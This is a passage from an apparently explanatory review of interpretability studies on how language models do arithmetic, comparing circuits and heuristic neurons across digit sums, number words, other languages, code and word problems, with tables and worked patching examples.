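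Two circuits chosen at random would also share some neurons. If each contained 1,000 neurons, or 1 percent of the total, they would share about 10, giving an index of 10 / 1,990 ≈ 0.005. More generally, two random sets that each contain a fraction *p* of the neurons have an expected index of about *p* / (2 − *p*).

| Format | How it expresses 48 + 24 | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the digit circuit (J) | Fraction of neurons shared | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across the 13 models |
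|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 48+24= | 87.4% | | | |
| English | forty-eight plus twenty-four equals | 36.4% | 0.145 | about 25% | 0.75 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y ocho más veinticuatro es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 | about 14% | 0.58 |
| Italian | quarantotto più ventiquattro fa | 6.8% | 0.069 | about 13% | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlaps are between 14 and 29 times the chance level, but chance is easy to exceed. Earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues suggests that the MLPs that produce a result are in the later layers, and any two arithmetic circuits would use those. If two circuits were chosen at random from the same quarter of the network, each would take up 4 percent of that quarter and their expected overlap would be 0.04 / 1.96 ≈ 0.02. The English overlap is still about seven times that, and the Italian overlap is more than three times.

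De Varda and colleagues don't report the overlap between circuits from two separate batches of digit sums. That overlap would be the ceiling for this comparison, so it is hard to judge how far 0.145 falls below a perfect match.

Some of the difference may come from how the model writes the answer rather than how it adds. The solved example in an English prompt is in English, so the model presumably has to write "seventy-two" instead of 72. A neuron that raises the score of the token 72 would not help with that. Such neurons would be active at the last position, and the comparison covers only that position. A model could therefore add in the same way in both formats and still show a modest overlap.

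In each of the 13 models, the English circuit shares most with the digit circuit, the Spanish one less and the Italian one least. Accuracy follows the same order. Models whose English circuit is closer to their digit circuit also tend to be better at English sums, with a correlation of 0.75. With only 13 models, though, the usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.34 to 0.92, and models from the same family aren't fully independent cases.

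It is also unclear whether low overlap causes low accuracy. More training on Spanish may give a model both a better-connected circuit and better answers. Or low accuracy may reduce the measured overlap, since scores averaged over many different wrong answers could be scattered across largely unrelated neurons.

### An unused circuit predicts failure

Comparing single items within one model and one language avoids some of these problems. For each item, de Varda and colleagues add up the scores of all the neurons in the digit circuit and call the total the item's loading. This total roughly estimates how far patching the whole digit circuit would move the model's preference on that item. If "forty-eight plus twenty-four" has a high loading, the neurons that matter for digit sums also matter for this sum in words.

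Items a model answered correctly had a higher average loading than items it got wrong, in every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The correlation between loading and correctness was positive and significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in which items a model gets right.

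Loading depends on a linear estimate, and it can count an effect twice when the effect passes from one circuit neuron through another. So the researchers also patched the neurons directly. On the flipped prompt, they overwrote the digit circuit's neurons with their values from the original prompt and measured how much of the preference returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, items where more of it returned were more often correct, and the link was significant in 32. The link was much weaker for an equal number of random neurons from the same layers. This is the best evidence in the study that the digit circuit contributes to the answer when the numbers are written in words. But the researchers again report a correlation, which doesn't measure how much the circuit contributes on an average item.

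Low loading predicts failure better than high loading predicts success. Items with low loading are almost always answered incorrectly. As loading increases, accuracy rises, but the outcome becomes harder to predict. For illustration, suppose accuracy is 2 percent at low loading and 40 percent at high loading. Predicting "wrong" for a low-loading item would be correct 98 percent of the time, but predicting "right" for a high-loading item would be correct only 40 percent of the time. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, would be 0.14 bits at low loading and 0.97 bits at high loading, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

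We would expect this if the digit circuit is close to necessary for these sums but far from sufficient. A model that uses it can still misread "cuarenta y ocho", drop a carry or write the wrong word at the end. Someone applying a finding from bare sums to other text therefore learns more from the circuit's absence than from its presence.

To test whether loading adds anything to simpler signals, de Varda and colleagues compared it with four others in Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes trained on digit problems to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The others were the average log-probability of the model's answer and the entropy of its next-token distribution just before answering, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. This answer entropy accounted for 11.9 percent of the variance in correctness in English, 20.4 percent in Spanish and 11.1 percent in Italian,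 compared with 11.0, 5.3 and 6.0 percent for loading. Loading did at least as well as both probes and stayed significant when the statistical model included all the other signals. But for predicting only whether an answer is likely to be right, answer entropy works better and takes much less compute.

Two further checks on Llama-3.1-8B used samples with 1,600 correct and 400 incorrect items in each format. A circuit located on the correct digit sums predicted accuracy in the three languages with correlations of 0.38, 0.30 and 0.38. A circuit located on the incorrect sums barely predicted accuracy (−0.05, 0.11 and 0.10), although a circuit located on 400 items is also noisier than one located on 1,600.

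In the other check, digits didn't seem to have a special status. A circuit located in any of the four formats predicted accuracy in all four, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. Circuits from the worded formats predicted accuracy in the other worded formats at least as well as the digit circuit did. De Varda and colleagues conclude that all four formats draw on a shared arithmetic circuit to different degrees. They acknowledge that they have no theory of why this is so, and that finding shared neurons doesn't show what those neurons compute. Work on individual neurons shared by sums, word problems and code addresses what the neurons compute.

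### Digits inside an English question

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also compares numerical and "verbal" arithmetic, but its verbal prompts keep the numbers in digits. The researchers tested only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on arithmetic, because their other two models split most of the numbers into several tokens. All five prompt variants are additions:

- a bare sum of two numbers, such as "10 + 50 ="
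- a bare sum of three numbers, such as "10 + 30 + 20 ="
- an English question that asks for "the addition of" two numbers
- the same question with "the sum of" instead
- a question that begins "How much is" and has "plus" between the numbers

The model answers between 96.8 and 99.8 percent of each variant correctly, so low accuracy doesn't complicate the results as it does in the multilingual study. A circuit here is a set of edges, which are connections between attention heads and MLPs. For each variant, the researchers used 600 prompts to score the edges with a refined form of attribution patching and kept the top 5 percent. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness, using the share-of-a-gap definition, on 200 test prompts of its own variant and of others.

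| Circuit found on | Two numbers | Three numbers | "addition of" | "sum of" | "how much is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | **0.93** | 0.90 | 1.00 | | |
| Three numbers | 0.93 | **0.90** | | | |
| "addition of" | 0.90 | | **0.97** | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| "sum of" | | | 0.99 | **1.00** | 1.03 |
| "how much is" | | | 0.96 | 0.97 | **1.00** |

Bold figures are for a circuit tested on its own variant. Blanks are pairs that differ in more than one respect, which the researchers left out. Scores above 1 mean that the circuit separates right from wrong answers more strongly than the full model does. Every figure lies between 0.90 and 1.03. The circuit for "10 + 50 =" is slightly more faithful on the "addition of" question (1.00) than that question's own circuit (0.97).

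By the paper's criterion, a transfer fails when a borrowed circuit scores below the variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test set would explain, which for arithmetic is between 1.3 and 3.1 points. Three of the five pairs transferred in both directions and two in only one. Even the failures were slight, since the largest shortfall in the table is about three points. With a cruder form of attribution patching, the two-number circuit did worse on sums of three numbers, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.91 for the three-number circuit.

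The paper's main result is much less favorable. Across all tasks and three models, circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs (32 percent). Only five of those pairs involve arithmetic.

| Task | Pairs | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Naming the person who receives something | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
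| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Nearly three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, so the overall rate is not good evidence about sums. Some failures on the box task are large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scores 0.27 on questions about the last, while the last box's own circuit scores 0.93.

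The ablation method limits what the arithmetic result shows. The researchers give every edge outside the circuit its activation from another sum in the same wording, such as "What is the addition of 31 and 12? Answer:" for the question about 20 and 40. Those activations contain the wrong numbers, but they still reflect that the text is an English question asking for a sum. A component like C, which reads "Together" in the cookie story, could therefore be outside the circuit and still work normally. So the matrix shows that the part of the mechanism that handles the numbers carries over from "10 + 50 =" to three English questions. It provides little evidence about the part that recognizes a request for addition, and every variant is an addition problem.

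Together the two studies suggest that whether numbers are written as digits or words matters more than the wording around them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses much the same edges for "How much is 20 plus 40?" as for a bare sum. In the other study, spelling out the numbers cuts accuracy by more than half, and the circuits share a quarter of their neurons. The comparison is loose because the first study measures shared edges in an instruction-tuned model, while the second measures shared neurons in 13 base models. The results are still mildly encouraging for transfer to benchmarks, since GSM8K problems mostly give their numbers in digits.

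### What low overlap means

In the arithmetic matrix, circuits that share only about half of their edges can still be highly faithful on each other's variants. The circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" have a Jaccard index of 0.35, so they share about half of their edges. The index is 0.36 for the two-number and three-number circuits, and it averages 0.53 between pairs of the three English questions. The same paper reports 0.026 for random sets of edges and 0.58 for circuits from two halves of a single variant, so even repeating the search on the same variant replaces about a quarter of the edges.

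Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that low overlap between circuits is normal, based on a copying task in which only the frequency of the words changes. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands had an overlap of 0.366, but circuits from repeated searches within a single band had an overlap of only 0.385, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence of specialization.

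They then tested directly whether the edges found in only one band's circuit were specialized for that band. They added those edges to a core shared by all bands and measured accuracy. Specialized edges should have helped mainly on their own band, but in Pythia-1.4B these edges raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and by 0.73 on the others. The search has to drop some of the redundant routes, and small differences in the input can determine which ones it keeps.

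Removing the ten filler words from each sequence, which is closer to a change of template, also had little effect. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the long and short versions had an overlap of 0.539, but each worked nearly as well on the other version as on its own. The long version's circuit was right 92.4 percent of the time on long sequences and 88.9 percent on short ones. The short version's circuit was right 80.4 percent of the time on long sequences and 82.7 percent on short ones.

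Wu and colleagues take the opposite view, based on a different kind of change. When they changed the template, they found that verb-agreement circuits in GPT-2 small split into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group but almost none between them. The split also appeared in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks, naming the recipient and completing a year so that it is later than another, though none of the three tasks is a sum.

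Noise in the search can't explain that pattern, since it would lower the overlap within groups too. Wu and colleagues had also reduced the noise with a better way of scoring edges. The standard method divides the path between the corrupted and clean prompts into steps, then multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient. Their version multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and adds the results. If an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and its gradient is 2 and then 0, the standard score is 1 · (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 and the new one is 2 · 0.9 + 0 · 0.1 = 1.8. The new score better reflects that nearly all the change happened while the activation mattered. Circuits found this way were at least as stable as standard ones when the researchers drew a new batch of prompts.

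They also looked for a way to get one circuit per task. In models trained to have very few nonzero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount. Overlap may have increased only because a smaller set of components has to serve many purposes.

The two papers come closest to testing the same thing on verb agreement in Pythia-160M. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their study on this task, again varying how common the nouns were. In Pythia-160M, one of their models, circuits from different frequency bands had an overlap of 0.69, against 0.71 for repeated searches within a band, and each circuit worked nearly as well on the other bands. Wu and colleagues found template-specific circuits for the same task and model. The two teams used different search methods, but on this one task and model, the circuit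 stayed about the same with rarer nouns and changed with a new sentence pattern.

Wu and colleagues mostly don't test whether a circuit found on one template works on the others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* does, and its results suggest that transfer depends on the task. Changing names to letters in the recipient task broke transfer in both directions in all three models, while rewording an addition problem lowered scores by at most three points.

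The overlap index alone can't show whether two circuits implement the same mechanism. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers with two separate mechanisms, the circuits had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected by chance for circuits of that size. The single mechanism in Pythia-1.4B gave 0.366, which isn't much higher. The two cases could be told apart because, in the small transformers, edges specific to one mechanism were useless for the other. De Varda and colleagues' figure of 0.145 for English has a chance level of 0.005 and no known ceiling, so it is compatible with a single mechanism that produces answers in two vocabularies. Their patching results point that way, but they didn't run the digit circuit alone on English sums, which would be a more direct test.

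### Keeping what eight templates share

If each template yields a somewhat different circuit, researchers can search on several templates and keep the parts that recur. *The Validation Gap* does this with eight word-problem templates and four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt tells a story, gives a line of reasoning with an equation such as "5 + 8 = 13", and asks whether the reasoning is correct. The paper's main circuits detect errors in that reasoning. To find a second set of circuits, which compute the sum, the researchers cut the prompt off after the equals sign and paired it with the same story containing different numbers.

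For each template they ranked the edges by attribution patching and added them until the circuit's faithfulness was between 99 and 101 percent. The templates differ in length, so they labelled positions by role, such as "first number in the equation" or "equals sign", which allowed an edge in one template to count as the same edge in another. They then computed, for every edge *e*,

f(e) = (number of the eight circuits that contain e) / 8

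and kept the edges for which f(e) is at least some threshold τ. The paper calls the result a soft intersection. Take four edges that appear in eight, six, five and two of the circuits. A threshold of 1/8 keeps all of them, 5/8 keeps the first three, and 8/8 keeps only one.

In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the eight circuits for detecting a wrong result in the equation, one per template, had between 142 and 721 edges. Keeping the edges found in at least five of the eight gave a combined circuit of 245 edges, with an average faithfulness of about 100 percent across the templates. The templates agreed more closely for errors in the final answer, where the 53 edges common to all eight circuits were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. For the circuits that compute the sum, the researchers chose the edges common to all eight templates in every model.

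Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit can fail when there is a lot of redundancy. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges common to all five of their conditions recovered only 14 percent of the circuits' accuracy, while edges present in at least three of the five recovered at least 99 percent. A threshold somewhat below 8/8 keeps routes that the search happened to drop on one template.

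Pooling the prompts before the search would be simpler, but it can hide the fact that different templates use separate mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an even mix of sums and box questions. The resulting circuit looked like a single mechanism for both, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums, which suggests that the mixed circuit combined two separate mechanisms. A soft intersection with a high threshold is safer because, if the templates relied on separate mechanisms, few edges would survive and faithfulness would drop sharply.

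*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* instead proposes grouping prompts by their attribution patterns and searching for a circuit within each group. The grouping separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. On the remaining pairs, including all the arithmetic ones, the groups were not consistently more informative than random groups.

The eight templates in *The Validation Gap* are still fairly alike. Each adds two single-digit numbers to get a two-digit total, and the reasoning spells out the equation, so the circuit for computing the sum doesn't need to identify the operation from the story. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same eight templates on which they report faithfulness. A stricter test would combine the circuits from seven templates and try the result on the eighth, which would show whether the shared edges also work for a wording that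 wasn't used to find them.

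## Heuristic neurons found on bare sums, tested on word problems and code

Edges that recur across templates show where a model adds, but not how. Nikankin and colleagues argue that a model adds bare sums by combining many neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as "the result is between 240 and 270", rather than by using a single procedure. The rules determine the answer only in combination. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics. Another team has since looked for the same neurons in word problems and Python code.

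### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama-3-8B. They used bare expressions with two numbers up to 300, and left out solved examples to keep components that only read those examples out of the circuit. Llama-3-8B gets 97 percent of the additions and 84 percent of the multiplications right, and the researchers used only problems the model solves. They patched activations into each problem from a random one with a different answer, such as from "21+17=" into "226-68=".

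Few attention heads matter. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads in all, while multiplication needs 20. Three heads serve all four operations, and each copies one token's information to the equals sign. Head 21 in layer 16 copies the first number, head 13 in layer 15 copies the second, and head 2 in layer 2 copies the operator. The circuit worked as well when the researchers blocked earlier attention from bringing other information to the positions of the two numbers and the operator, so each head seems to copy only information about its own token.

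Once both numbers and the operator have reached the equals sign, the MLPs from layer 16 onward produce the answer. The researchers patched the neurons one at a time and found that 200 per layer, about 1.5 percent, are enough for high faithfulness. They then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Most of the plots fit one or more of these types:

- Range: the neuron is active when a value lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180.
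- Remainder: it is active when a value leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- Digit pattern: it is active when a value has certain digits in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Equal numbers: it is active when both numbers are the same.
- Several results: it promotes a few unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8 (division only).

For the first three types, the value may be one of the numbers or the result. Neurons that respond to the result often directly raise the scores of matching answers, and Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics. Neurons that respond to one of the numbers are usually indirect heuristics, whose output later layers use.

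### 42 + 212, neuron by neuron

Nikankin and colleagues list four neurons from the addition circuit of Llama-3-8B. The last column of the table applies each neuron's label to 42 + 212 = 254.

| Neuron | Labels | Numbers its output raises most | Expected on 42 + 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, no. 10226 | First number up to 50 or up to 100; second number up to 100 | 922, 169, 322 | Active, since 42 is small |
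| Layer 17, no. 1463 | First or second number leaves remainder 2 after division by 5 | 2, 542, 792 | Active, since both numbers do |
| Layer 31, no. 9208 | Result from 240 to 270 or from 250 to 300; tens digit 5 | 254, 255, 253 | Active |
| Layer 31, no. 2919 | Result has tens digit 6, or ends in 64 | 164, 163, 464 | Inactive |

The first two are indirect heuristics, and the numbers they promote have no clear connection to the sum. Neuron 9208 does promote 254, but it promotes 255 and 253 almost as much, so the model needs other neurons to distinguish them.

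For example, suppose the model had four result rules, each worth one point. Two are neuron 9208's range and tens-digit rules, counted separately, and the other two are made-up remainder rules.

| Candidate answer | From 240 to 270 | Tens digit 5 | Even | Remainder 4 after division by 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 258 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
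| 264 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 154 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The right answer scores one point more than the runner-up, even though every rule also supports several wrong answers. In the real model, thousands of neurons contribute by varying amounts.

The criterion for labeling a neuron is fairly loose. For example, about 7,900 pairs of numbers up to 300 have a sum from 240 to 270. To test a neuron for that range, the researchers take the 7,900 pairs that activate it most strongly and check whether at least 60 percent of them have a sum in the range. By this standard, 91 percent of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation received at least one label.

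To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons with a given label. On problems that fit the label, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. It fell less on other problems. The drop was only partial because several other rules support the same answer and some neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their label. The researchers also took one problem at a time and switched off neurons whose labels fit that problem. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose labels didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

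In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong answers had more fitting neurons on average, but together those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that these patterns reflect distinct groups of neurons in Llama-3-8B for the hundreds, tens and units digits, rather than a collection of separate rules. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 would then belong to the hundreds group, and a neuron for even results to the units group. They base this on a small sample of neurons and present it as preliminary. The choice between the two accounts matters little for the transfer question, since in both, late neurons at the last token promote parts of the answer.

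### Finding the neurons in three formats

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons do the arithmetic in other kinds of text. They used three base models from the Llama-3 family and wrote each calculation as a bare sum, as Python code and as a word problem. The word problems are templated, and each asks for a single operation on two numbers. The model has to give the answer as its next token, without writing any steps. These problems are much closer in naturalness to the cookie story than to GSM8K.

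Some formats are harder than others. Multiplication shows this best because only 2,520 problems have a single-token answer, so the researchers could try them all.

| Model | Python code | Bare expression | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 75.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.3% | 65.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.3% | 21.0% | 48.2% |

All three models multiply best in code, and the smallest does better on word problems than on bare expressions. So bare expressions, which researchers choose for their simplicity, aren't always the easiest for a model.

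The search for neurons has five steps:

1. For each operation and format, collect 200 problems that the model solves, with answers as varied as possible. Use 100 to find the neurons and 100 to test them.
2. Train a probe on each layer to see where the answer becomes readable at the last token. In Llama-3-8B the probe first passes 50 percent accuracy at layer 19 in all three formats. Search from layer 16 upward.
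3. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching and keep the best 2,000 in each layer.
4. Measure the effect of those 2,000 with real activation patching and rank them again, usually keeping the top 200.
5. Take the neurons that appear on the lists for all three formats.

Step 4 guards against the errors of attribution patching, at least for neurons that reach the top 2,000. Step 3 ranks each neuron by the mean of its scores plus their standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation rewards variation, although Naganna and colleagues say the ranking favors consistent effects. A neuron that scores 0.5 on every problem gets 0.5, while one with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 0.7. This may suit heuristic neurons, since a neuron for results from 240 to 270 should matter a lot on a few problems and little on the rest.

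The overlap, a Jaccard index for three lists, peaks when each list holds about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, then declines as the lists grow. Three random sets of 100 neurons from a layer of about 14,000 would almost never have a neuron common to all three. The peak therefore suggests that a small core of neurons matters in every format, while the neurons ranked below it matter more in one format than in the others.

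For addition in Llama-3-8B, the shared set contains 784 neurons, about 49 per layer. If these come from the top 200 per layer in each format, roughly three quarters of each format's list is not shared. Noise in the ranking could explain part of that. Here too, the ceiling for the overlap is unknown. Division is the least certain case because whole-number quotients give few distinct answers.

### Keeping or removing the shared neurons

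The keep-only test keeps the shared neurons and replaces all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onward with their average activations. On addition and subtraction, the model comes close to full performance with roughly 100 to 500 neurons kept per layer. Performance on multiplication and division improves more gradually as more neurons are kept. The knockout test replaces only the shared neurons. Performance then drops quickly, whereas replacing the same number of random neurons has little effect.

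Both results hold in all three formats, which is good evidence that the late MLPs rely on many of the same neurons for bare sums, code and word problems. Naganna and colleagues call these neurons necessary and sufficient, but their claim covers only the late MLPs, because they left all attention heads and all layers below 16 unchanged in both tests.

In a word problem, that untouched part of the model has to find the numbers, infer the operation and bring this information to the last token. If it does, the late neurons receive much the same input as in a bare sum, and the test covers only what happens after that. Naganna and colleagues leave the attention heads to future work. Another team found a sparse subgraph for the routing stage, but it fails on word problems.

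The intact parts also inflate the faithfulness scores. A faithfulness of zero corresponds to a model with everything ablated, including attention, but the keep-only test never ablates attention. Suppose the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.4, and a model without any late MLP neurons 0.7. Then a circuit with none of those neurons has a faithfulness of (0.7 − 0.4) / (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.5. The fair comparison is with random neurons, and the shared set scores higher than those for every operation and format.

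These tests also don't strictly measure transfer from bare sums, because a neuron enters the shared set only if it already ranks high on word problems and code. To test transfer, one would choose the top neurons on bare sums alone, keep only those neurons when running the model on word problems, and compare the result with the result when keeping the word problems' own top neurons instead.

Some neurons may be shared because they help the model output a number, whether or not it has calculated anything. Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-J with questions that state how many of two kinds of object Paul has and ask for one of the two counts, so the model only has to copy a number from the text. For each task, they identified the 400 most important of the 4,096 entries in the output of one late MLP. Sums and copying questions shared 22 percent of these entries, compared with 9.8 percent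 expected by chance and 50 percent shared between sums in digits and sums in number words. Producing a number thus explains some of the overlap between arithmetic formats but probably not most of it. Naganna and colleagues have no copying task, so it is unclear how far this applies to their 784 neurons.

### Repairing a failed sum

A third experiment looked at cases where, for example, the model solves 42 + 212 in a story but gets "42+212=" wrong. The researchers ran the story, stored the shared neurons' activations at the last token, and wrote them into the same neurons during the failed run. They tried up to 600 such pairs for each operation and direction.

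With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions in Llama-3-8B, whether the donor run was a word problem or code. It repaired 80 to 85 percent of failed multiplications. For divisions, it repaired about 90 percent with word problems as donors, but the results were less stable with code. Using random neurons instead repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that when a model solves a problem in one format and fails in another, it mostly uses the same circuit in both, but the circuit is in a different state.

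A simpler explanation is that the donor run has already solved the problem, so the patch may just copy in the finished answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an activation copied from a late layer reflects everything the donor run did in earlier layers. Here the patches start at layer 16 and continue past layer 19, where a probe can already read the answer. Also, on bare additions, 1,813 of the 2,304 labels (79 percent) given to the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B describe the answer.

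Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, neuron 9208 promotes 254 and nearby numbers whenever it is active, whether the problem is a story or a bare sum. If we set it and enough similar neurons to the values they had in a donor run whose answer was 254, the model should output 254. This repair would work even if the model solved stories and bare sums in entirely different ways before reaching these neurons.

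Earlier experiments on arithmetic prompts support this reading. In GPT-J, the late MLPs at the last token accounted for 40.2 percent of the MLPs' total patching effect, but only 4.4 percent when Stolfo and colleagues paired problems with the same answer. Baeumel and colleagues changed single digits of the answer. When they patched the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the output became 573, the original answer with the donor's last digit. In Llama-3-8B this worked for 51 percent of additions. When the donor was 347 + 415 = 762, the patch mainly favored 572 over 582, which means it transferred the donor's last digit but not the carry from 7 + 5.

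Naganna and colleagues planned two controls, one with random neurons and one with a mismatched donor (a solved problem with different numbers). The table shows the effect each control should have on a failed "42+212=" under three explanations of the repairs.

| Patch | If it copies the donor's answer | If it switches on an idle circuit | If any disturbance helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons, donor 42 + 212 | 254 | 254 | 254 |
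| Shared neurons, donor 30 + 88 | Moves towards 118 | 254 | 254 |
| Random neurons, donor 42 + 212 | No repair | No repair | 254 |

The random control rules out the last explanation, which matters because disturbances do sometimes help. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used human-written GSM8K problems and copied single residual-stream vectors from a run with written steps into a run prompted for the answer alone. When they replaced the successful vectors with random ones of the same length, 20.7 percent still led to the right answer. Their models could write freely after the patch, which gives a disturbance more ways to help than when only the next token counts.

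Only the mismatched donor can separate the first two explanations, but Naganna and colleagues describe this control without giving its results. Judging by the digit experiments, the output would probably move towards 118. That would show that the patch carries information about the donor's particular problem, but not whether this is the finished answer or some earlier step. A donor such as 130 + 124, which has the right answer but different numbers, would help settle that. If it repaired as many failed sums as the matching donor, the answer alone could explain the repairs.

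Copying an answer would also repair a failure whatever caused it. For example, if the model misreads a story and subtracts instead of adding, an activation pattern that promotes the correct sum will still fix the output. So a high repair rate can't show that the failed run was using the right circuit in the wrong state.

The reported repairs are also limited because they only use word problems and code to fix failed bare sums. The opposite direction matters more for natural text. On multiplication, it also offers more failures to study, since Llama-3-8B gets 875 of the word problems wrong but only 621 of the bare expressions. Even if repairs in that direction succeeded, the same objection about copied answers would apply.

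The keep-only and knockout tests avoid this problem because they never import activations from a run that solved the same problem in another format. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* likewise transfers only the choice of edges from one task to another, so all activations come from the task being tested. The keep-only and knockout results are less dramatic than the 97 percent, but they are better evidence on whether neurons are shared.

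### The same neurons with different labels

Naganna and colleagues also labeled the shared neurons separately in each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' labels, and grouped the labels into families such as "result range" or "operand remainder". Averaged over the four operations in Llama-3-8B, only 30.6 percent of neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats. Yet the average Jaccard similarity between two formats was 0.75.

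These figures are compatible because a neuron can belong to several families, and an exact match requires all of them to be the same in all three formats. For example, a neuron might belong to the families result range, result remainder and result pattern on bare sums and in code, but only to the last two in word problems. It isn't an exact match, but its similarity is 1 between bare sums and code and 2/3 for each of the other two pairs, averaging 0.78. The index for all three formats together is 0.67, close to the reported average of 0.64. A neuron can also lose a family because of the cutoff, for example if its strongest pairs fit the rule 61 percent of the time in one format and 59 percent in another.

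So "the same neurons" means neurons at the same location in the network. The locations match by construction, because the shared set includes only neurons that appear on all three lists. Whether they also do the same job depends on the operation.

| Operation | Shared neurons | With a label | Exact match | Exact match by chance | Similarity | Similarity by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
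| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 |

To estimate chance, the researchers shuffled the labels among the neurons within each format. Agreement is far above chance in every row, although shuffled labels already give a similarity of 0.57 for multiplication, which makes its actual 0.76 less impressive. The similarities here come from the shuffling test and average 0.66, compared with 0.75 in the paper's main results. The gap is widest for addition and division, which have the most unlabeled neurons, so the two calculations may treat those neurons differently. About a quarter of the shared addition neurons fit none of the families, and we can't learn what they do from the label comparison.

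Some of the agreement also comes from the method itself. To decide whether a neuron has a result rule, the method multiplies the neuron's activation by the scores its output vector gives to the possible answers. Those scores come from the weights, so they are the same in every format and make the labels more likely to agree even if the activations differ. Shuffling labels among neurons doesn't correct for this. Labels for the two operands use only activations and would be a cleaner test, but Naganna and colleagues don't report agreement for them separately. For addition, they count 167 labels for operand ranges on bare sums, 175 in word problems and 96 in code, while labels for result ranges stay between 387 and 411.

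Agreement is weaker in the smaller models. The average exact match falls to 23 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and 17 percent in Llama-3.2-1B, though it stays above chance for every operation. All three models also come from one family. In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, a neuron for results from 240 to 270 would have no single token such as 254 to promote, so the mechanism might differ even on bare sums.

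## A sparse subgraph that solves sums and fails on word problems

Naganna and colleagues left open how the numbers in a story reach the neurons that add them. Mamidanna and colleagues studied that earlier stage on bare sums. They cut most of the connections between tokens in Llama-3-8B, leaving a sparse subgraph. It still solves nearly every three-number addition that the full model solves, but it gets almost none of the cookie stories right.

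### Two ways to cut tokens off from each other

To find out how much exchange between tokens a sum needs, Mamidanna and colleagues use two tools.

Context-aware mean ablation removes what a token's residual stream holds about the other numbers in the prompt, but keeps what it holds about the kind of prompt. The method replaces the residual stream h(t, l) at position *t* after layer *l* with

h̃(t, l) = E[ h′(t, l) | token′(t) = token(t) ]

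The primes stand for prompts from the same template with other numbers, and the average covers only those with the same token at position *t*. For example, the value for the token 24 in "48+24=" is the average of the residual stream at 24 over prompts such as "3+24=" and "71+24=". Ordinary mean ablation would also include prompts with other numbers in that position, which would erase the information that the token is 24.

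| Position in "48+24=" | Numbers the average varies | What it still holds about the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | None, since no number comes before it | 48 |
| + | The first | Nothing |
| 24 | The first | 24 |
| = | Both | Nothing |

Information about each number therefore remains only at that number's position. As in ordinary mean ablation, the averages still reflect that the text is an addition problem.

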